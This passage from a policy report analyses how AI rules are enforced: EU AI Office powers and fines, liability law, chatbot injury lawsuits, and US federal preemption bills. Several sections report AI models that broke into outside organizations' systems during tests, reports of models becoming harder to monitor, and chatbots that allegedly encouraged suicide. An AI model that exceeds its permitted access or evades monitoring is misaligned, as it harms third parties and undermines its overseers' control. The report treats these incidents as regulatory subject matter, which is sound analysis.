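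*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's formal powers as an escalating sequence, but the office can skip steps. It can fine a provider for a past violation without first ordering a correction. However, it can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can request as much access as the provider's own engineers have, including to its weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They can also make the provider switch off logging of their access, because a provider that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them.

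The Commission can block a model before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and preliminary evidence of a violation. But this power comes from the Commission's own implementing regulation and is not in the Act's original articles on general-purpose models. A provider could argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted.

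Outside experts can also start the process. A simple majority of the AI Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent members, can alert the office to a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and require measures.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file, but its own staff get a redacted version because the file may contain competitors' secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and steps in its investigation restart that period, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office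 restart 5-year fining clock* that a further draft would let six kinds of step restart the period, up to a ten-year limit. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak (2026). A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

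In October, the office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The request to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

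The Commission has asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on the same subjects on October 9.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

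If the Commission goes ahead, the companies' best defense is probably the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That reading gives the word some purpose, and it fits the OpenAI case fairly well because one of the models involved went on sale during the incident. But it would be a risky basis for the first fine under the Act, since a court might well find that the exemption left the companies' duty unclear. Binding commitments on how the companies contain their tests would avoid that problem and might achieve more than a fine.

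### How large the fines are

The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Company A, with turnover of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million. For Company B, with turnover of $200 million, 3 percent is $6 million, so the €15 million figure applies. That is roughly 8 percent of B's turnover, compared with 3 percent of A's.

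A provider that ignores an information request or refuses access to its model risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the main duties, because Article 101 of the Act lists these failures together and sets one limit for all of them. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for ignoring a request or refusing access, which conflicts with the Article.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Company A | Company B |
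|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $60 million | €15 million |
| EU, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | About $140 million | €35 million |
| EU, disclosure duties and, from December 2027, high-risk duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $60 million | €15 million |
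| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same | Not covered |
| US export controls | Civil: about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | Same, per violation | Same, per violation |

The EU AI Act's bans, disclosure duties and high-risk duties also bind companies that only deploy AI. National authorities enforce most of those rules, but the AI Office takes over when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. Illinois will also rely on civil penalties. South Korea's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and its government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

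California's $1 million penalty equals about four and a half hours of Company A's revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so the attorney general could argue that each model released without the promised test, or perhaps each day of noncompliance, is a separate violation. Even 20 violations would cost Company A only 1 percent of its annual revenue. New York's original act would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated those figures down.

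The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days of A's revenue. Suppose A could launch a model a month earlier by skipping a required evaluation, and the extra month is worth $50 million in sales. A purely financial calculation would favor skipping the evaluation unless A thought the chance of a maximum fine was above 83 percent. No regulator catches and fully punishes that large a share of violations. A's directors would also consider its reputation, but fines of this size are not enough by themselves to deter a violation.

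A withdrawal order is much more expensive. If a quarter of A's revenue came from the EU, losing that market for six weeks would cost it about $58 million, nearly as much as the maximum fine. The state laws have no equivalent. SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general order a developer to fix or withdraw a model, though he might seek an injunction under California's general law on unfair business practices.

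### Staff, and the first year of SB 53

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's programming model has led to no known penalty. The attorney general's office may be investigating privately, and eleven months without a public case is weak evidence of how a new law will be enforced. But SB 53 did not create a dedicated enforcement office, so the lawyers needed for these cases are also needed for the state's other prosecutions. New York's new office should have steadier funding because large developers will pay for it.

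The EU has more people working on this, but not many. The AI Office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. These officials have to read the replies from more than 30 companies, talk to providers and prepare any cases. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants stronger enforcement, has recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

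A small office can still bring one or two good cases a year, but it is harder for it to notice what providers don't disclose. Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That capacity seems more urgent than higher fines, because the office has to be able to check safety reports to know which companies to fine.

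### Why software makers have rarely paid for defects

An injured person can sue a software company without waiting for a regulator, but doing so has usually not been worth the expense. Vendors' licenses cap what customers can recover, as in the case of the contractor with the faulty bidding program. American courts add a second barrier, the economic loss rule. Most software failures cost the buyer money without injuring anyone or damaging other property, and in those cases the buyer generally has to rely on the contract and can't sue for negligence or a defective product.

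The airline Delta has run into both barriers. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta canceled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta continue with claims that included gross negligence. Liability caps often don't cover gross negligence, so a customer who can show only ordinary carelessness has a much weaker case.

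Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives companies that host other people's content a further defense by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum. The protection doesn't cover content that the company helped to create. Because a chatbot generates its own sentences, its developer has a weak claim to Section 230, and the two legislators who wrote the provision, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have argued that it doesn't apply. The developer has a stronger claim when the chatbot mostly quotes or summarizes a web page.

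The older defenses are therefore weaker for AI developers than for cloud companies. A license also binds only the person who accepted it, so if Company A's model breaks into a stranger's servers, Company A can't use its terms of service as a defense. It could still argue that the victim lost only money, and a court would have to decide whether copied data and weeks of repair work count as property damage.

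### The EU's new product liability rules

Europe is removing some of these barriers by statute. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it only through the cloud. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

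Two provisions should help claimants who can't inspect how a model works. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

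Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains liable after a product's sale for defects that arise from updates it makes, or from its failure to supply a needed security update, as long as it controls the product. A developer that changes a model behind an API every few weeks keeps that control for as long as it offers the service.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and destroyed or corrupted private data. Suppose Company A's agent, told to tidy a folder, deletes everything in it. A family could claim the cost of recovering its photographs, but a wedding photographer could not claim for her clients' pictures, because she used them professionally. She would have to rely on Company A's terms of service.

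Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive either, because it is a company. An individual hurt by an escaped research prototype would face another obstacle, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. The directive is better suited to injuries from a faulty household robot than to the incidents that worried regulators in 2026.

It is also unclear how courts will treat bad advice. The directive covers software but not information, so a publisher isn't liable under it for an error in an e-book. American law draws a similar line. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case brought by two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. If a chatbot identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, its developer will compare the chatbot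 to the encyclopedia, and the victim will reply that a defective program produced the answer. The victim's argument seems better, since the developer designed and tested the system that chose the words, but no European court has yet applied the new directive to this question.

Because it is a directive, courts will apply it through national laws. If a country adopts its law late, victims there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

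The Commission had planned a companion law for harms that the directive leaves out, such as discrimination. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would still have required claimants to prove fault, but it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. An applicant wrongly refused by the French bank's tool must therefore rely on national discrimination law, data protection law and the explanation rights in the AI Act.

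### Injury suits against chatbot companies

The most developed American cases concern people who died or became ill after long conversations with a chatbot. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the service's design made him emotionally dependent on a chatbot and failed to protect him. She also sued Google, which had close business ties with the company.

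In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and those of several other families. The ruling is useful to later plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it.

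OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in California that November. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. None of these cases had reached a verdict by early 2026.

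Causation is the hardest issue for the families, since many things contribute to a suicide. But the service stores the conversations, which gives the families evidence that victims of other AI harms may lack. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, for example, the victims might never learn which model it was.

The lawsuits have probably already changed products. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Legislators and the press were pressing the companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

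Claims for damage to reputation have been harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host couldn't show any loss.

Deployers can also be liable for a model's statements to their customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay about 800 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on its website gave incorrect information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

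### The record with software and cloud companies

The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive or unfair practice. It usually negotiates an order instead, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of misleading users about privacy. In 2019, when it was a much larger company, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

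Security cases follow the same pattern. The FTC accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of weak security that had led to several breaches between 2019 and 2022. Its final order, in May 2025, imposed no fine but required a proper security program and an outside assessment every two years. These requirements resemble the duties in the AI framework laws, but the FTC imposed them on GoDaddy only after customers had been harmed.

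The FTC has also ordered the deletion of AI models. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion removes the benefit of a violation, which a fine may not do. Under such an order, Company A would lose a model that cost far more than $60 million to train.

Two other cases show that FTC orders can be overturned or withdrawn, which should worry anyone enforcing AI rules. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a "reasonable" security program without telling the company what to do. Regulators enforcing vaguely worded AI frameworks could have the same difficulty. In December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy, the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews,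 one year into the order's 20-year term.

European privacy regulators can impose large fines on a first offense, but they take a long time. The Irish data protection authority supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It began investigating Meta's transfers of data to the United States in August 2020 and fined the company €1.2 billion in May 2023. It opened a similar inquiry into TikTok in September 2021 and fined it €530 million in May 2025. By late 2025, the authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million, mostly because companies had appealed.

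A foreign company with no European assets can also refuse to pay. Several authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of about €100 million, and the company has disputed their power to fine it. An AI developer with paying customers in the EU has more to lose, since the Commission could stop its sales there.

Christoph points out that the Commission fines model providers itself, which should avoid the division of work among national authorities that slowed GDPR cases. But the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is only moderately encouraging. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long, a decision would come around the start of 2029, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

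The AI Office's information requests and compliance talks are therefore likely to influence companies sooner than its fines. According to Christoph, platforms likewise adjusted to the Digital Services Act once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This influence depends on companies believing that a fine or an order will eventually follow.

### What each remedy can prevent

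Fines work best against failures that are cheap to avoid and easy to prove, such as a missing framework or a late incident report. A sensible company would not risk a $60 million fine to save the cost of publishing a document. Fines work badly when compliance means delaying an important launch, or when it is unclear exactly what the standard required.

Corrective orders can stop harm that is still going on. If Company A's model was found to give useful help with biological weapons, an order to restrict it would protect people immediately, whereas a fine two years later would not. But the order does little if it comes after others have downloaded the weights. It can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that had built its patient records software on the model and would need a replacement within days. Officials may therefore hesitate to use the power until the danger is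 obvious.

Liability covers harms that legislators did not list. No state framework law covers Company B, so in the United States the prospect of a lawsuit may constrain it more than any AI statute. Liability also compensates victims, while fines normally go to the treasury. But a court can act only when somebody can identify the company and prove a loss. Liability therefore works fairly well for one seriously injured user, but rather badly for a million people who each received slightly worse credit terms.

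A lawsuit is also a weak deterrent when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay. For dangerous activities such as driving and running nuclear plants, governments usually address this by requiring insurance, because an insurer that may have to pay has a reason to inspect. None of the framework laws requires insurance, and American insurers have been moving away from such coverage. In January 2026, some gained access to standard policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

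## State law, federal bills and which of them prevails

In the United States, Company A's framework, audit and reporting duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could replace these laws, add federal rules to them, or leave them alone. By early December 2026 it had enacted no general law on frontier models, though members of both parties had proposed several.

### Floors and ceilings

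Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress often includes a clause that defines which state laws a statute preempts. If it doesn't, courts mainly ask whether a company could obey both laws and whether the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and about 30 states require more. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law does. In 2003, California banned most commercial email to people who hadn't agreed to receive it. Two weeks before the ban was due to take effect, President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most state spam laws and let companies send such email until the recipient opted out.

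A federal law that sets a ceiling on state AI rules can itself be strict. Congress could pass a strict AI law and forbid states to add to it, or a weak one that leaves states free to do much more.

### The order of December 11, 2025

Congress has twice refused to impose a general ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. That fall, Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 that targeted state laws by other means.

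The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allowed, to withhold part of the funding in a $42 billion broadband program from states that had them. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. The president's advisers were to draft recommendations for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave states free to protect children and to choose what AI they buy. The White House published those recommendations in March 2026.

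The executive order does not displace any state law by itself. The Constitution gives that effect to federal statutes and treaties, and an executive order is neither. The order can only instruct officials, so carrying out its threats depends on the courts and Congress. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law is unlawful. A grant condition needs some basis in the statute that created the grant, because Congress controls federal spending. The communications regulator would need statutory authority over AI models, and it is hard to see which statute provides it.

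The task force's broadest argument is that state AI laws burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

As of December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The department's main case so far is xAI's suit over Colorado's discrimination law, which it joined in April. The closest comparison for SB 53 is a separate xAI suit over AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. A judge refused to suspend that law in March 2026. The decision is mildly encouraging for defenders of SB 53, which also relies mostly on disclosure, but it was an early ruling on a different statute.

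### What the federal bills would do

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (outline) | Senate draft, as reported | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Above 10^26 operations; two heavier tiers | Frontier developers | Most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced systems |
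| Main duties | Framework, transparency and incident reports | Same, with federal minimum standards for frameworks | Framework, transparency and incident reports | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Be able to slow, suspend or shut down models |
| Auditors | Licensed, every six months | Yearly audit; licensed assessors for the top tier | Outside check | Who tests is in dispute | Unclear |
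| Emergency power | None | Commerce can restrict a model | Yes, for serious and immediate danger | Government can block a release | Homeland Security can order action |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties | Unclear | Unclear |
| State law | Ceiling on model development laws for three years | Ceiling on three subjects, with no end date | Floor | Ceiling | Unclear |

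Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Most of its frontier rules follow the state laws, but its rules for auditors would be a bigger change. Auditors would need a federal license, and would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its framework, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. An Illinois auditor has no clear basis for judging whether safeguards are adequate.

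The draft would also have overridden any state law that specifically targets AI model development. Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but "net-negative as written" because of that override. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many state laws don't separate development from use. A chatbot law, for example, might regulate how a company offers the product but also require changes to how it trains the model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace AB 2013, among other laws.

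The override would have lasted three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the transparency and audit sections would also have expired after three years. If Congress had done nothing, state laws would have applied again just as the federal duties ended.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill with four other original cosponsors on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is the most detailed federal proposal.

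The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The $50 million revenue threshold would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few sales, which California's $500 million threshold leaves out. A laboratory with no product would still avoid the heavier duties.

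Large developers would have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and register with the federal government. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. This addresses the main complaint about the state laws, which is that companies set their own standard. Developers would also have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of the documents they publish with redactions.

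The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require incident reports within 72 hours. It counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor, who would report to the company and the government simultaneously at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test for a private firm to apply, because nobody can measure either side well and a developer that predicts enormous benefits could use them to justify a serious risk. The bill protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits, so an assessor who is too generous would mainly risk losing their license.

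The bill would also let the secretary of commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has most of what the unpublished pre-release framework seems to lack:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that the evidence supports the order.
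3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings, and can renew it only on new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington.

Courts couldn't review a provisional order before a final order is issued, except on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length could end before a judge considered its merits.

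No other part of the government, including the president, could restrict a model on the same ground. Officials could still justify another letter like the one in June by giving a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the model.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting stricter rules on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate deployers, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably also survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of it.

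The July text leaves at least three problems. First, it stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations". The sponsors have California's, New York's and Illinois's statutes in mind, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. But a state could argue that obligations already in force aren't new.

The ceiling on state law would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. In the meantime, Company A could take its California framework off its website without publishing a replacement. Keeping state law in force until the federal duties start would avoid this.

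The third problem is that the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it to cover smaller models. If Company B's model turned out to be dangerous, the official couldn't bring it under the federal law. California might try to cover it under state law by lowering the state's threshold to 10^25, as the proposed AB 1 would. But the ban on state incident-reporting rules covers any AI model, so Company B could have no duty to report incidents under either federal or state law. It is less clear whether the ban on disclosure and audit rules covers smaller models, because that ban depends on a definition of catastrophic risk that mentions only frontier models.

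### The other proposals

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants her state to be able to set its own safeguards, so the disagreement over state law isn't purely partisan. The outline isn't yet a bill, and its sponsors are still asking for comments. Trahan published revisions to her FRONTIER Act the same day, so the text she asks colleagues to support next year may differ from the July version.

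Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft based instead on a duty of care, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court. A duty of care covers dangers that no framework anticipated, but a company can't be sure in advance what satisfies it. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

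Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders the Homeland Security Department could give after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill's duty resembles the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 and would do little about weights that other people have downloaded.

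An older Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closest to licensing. According to ObjectSecurity's summary, it would bar developers from deploying certain advanced systems without going through a Department of Energy evaluation program, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill, as posted on Congress.wiki, also calls for a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill's sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders this September for a vote on their AI legislation.

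On October 7, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Company A under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act's duties in 2027 and all of them are in effect by 2029. Company A has taken in $3.5 billion over three years and spent $6 billion on AI, so it counts as a large developer but not a very large one.

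| | If the law is a floor | If the law is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must meet the federal minimum and all three state laws | Must meet the federal minimum |
| Audit | Federal, and Illinois's unless the state accepts the federal one | Federal |
| Incident reports | To Commerce, and to any state whose definition applies | To Commerce, which shares them with states that opt in |
| Registration | Commerce, New York and Illinois | Commerce, and probably nobody else |
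| Whistleblower rules | California and Illinois | Probably the same |
| A new state law like California's AB 1 | Applies in full | State evaluators blocked; shutdown rules might survive |

Most of the duplication in the middle column is paperwork. One detailed framework could satisfy all four governments, and Illinois is willing to accept a federal regime that includes independent audits. If A's model broke into another company's servers and A found out at 9 a.m. on Monday, A would probably have to file a federal report by 9 a.m. on Thursday under either version. Under the floor, A might also have to file three short state reports.

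The ceiling would not make A's existing duties easier overall. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a framework that was 60 days late could cost A $60 million, as much as the EU's maximum fine. California's penalty for the same failure might be $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft's penalties may be less stringent than the states', which reach $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. That may be right for several violations on the same day.

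A ceiling would mainly benefit A by protecting it from future state laws. If California put evaluators inside the company and New York required different ones with different powers, one combined document would no longer satisfy both states.

### One national rule or several

Supporters of a ceiling say a model is the same product everywhere. A developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may effectively set the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state agency lacks. Obernolte argues for uniform standards on these subjects and says the FRONTIER Act would give developers clear rules.

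The cost argument is fairly weak so far, because the three state laws are very similar and exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties. It would be stronger if ten more states passed laws with conflicting requirements.

Opponents of a federal ceiling point out that states have acted and Congress hasn't. CSIS describes the states as laboratories whose experiments could provide a model for a federal law, and the federal drafts copy whole passages from state laws. State laws also put pressure on Congress, because developers that dislike them have a reason to support a national law. A ceiling would remove most of that pressure once it passed, and if the federal rules proved weak, states couldn't add stronger ones.

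Congresswoman Lori Trahan would let states enforce the federal standard. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) compares this to children's privacy law and argues that with several enforcers the federal government isn't a "single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act also lets states enforce the standard, but a state's case would stop as soon as the US attorney general brought one over the same violations. It could resume only if the federal case were dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore stop the states' cases by bringing its own and settling it cheaply.

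Some critics of the June draft were satisfied with the narrower preemption. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow, conditional preemption but wants the government to provide the safety checks until a private market for them develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about another framework, saying that a government-run assessment with enough staff could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs.

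Accepting a narrow ceiling on state law in exchange for strong federal duties seems reasonable if the duties take effect before the ceiling and the ceiling covers no more than the duties do. The July text meets neither condition.

### What developers have asked for

The largest technology companies originally wanted federal law to override state law broadly. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pushing for the ten-year moratorium. Anthropic opposed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal law.

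OpenAI has long asked for one national standard. In August 2025, it suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to federal testing. A year later, after its models' break-ins, it asked California for additional rules. It still wants Congress to set the national standard, but its view of what state law should do in the meantime has changed.

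The AI industry is also spending on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favors a national framework over state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without strong federal ones. A company that supports "a national standard" may therefore want a demanding federal law or only relief from state laws, and it is hard to tell which until the standard's duties are written down.

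### Prospects from January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the other pending bills will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

Democrats will then run the committees and choose which bills get a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally replace Cruz as its chair. In October she released her own plan, which gives the federal government a role in testing models, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported. A floor now has a better chance than it had under Republican committee chairs.

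But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto anything that passes. Any law will need Republican support, and Republican leaders have generally wanted to override state laws in return. The White House has also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), although its own secret review process makes that position harder to defend. The most likely outcomes are a narrow federal limit on state laws, paired with stronger duties on companies, or no law at all. Company A should prepare for the New York and Illinois requirements that take effect on January 1, because Congress will not override them by then.

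### Data-breach laws and Section 230

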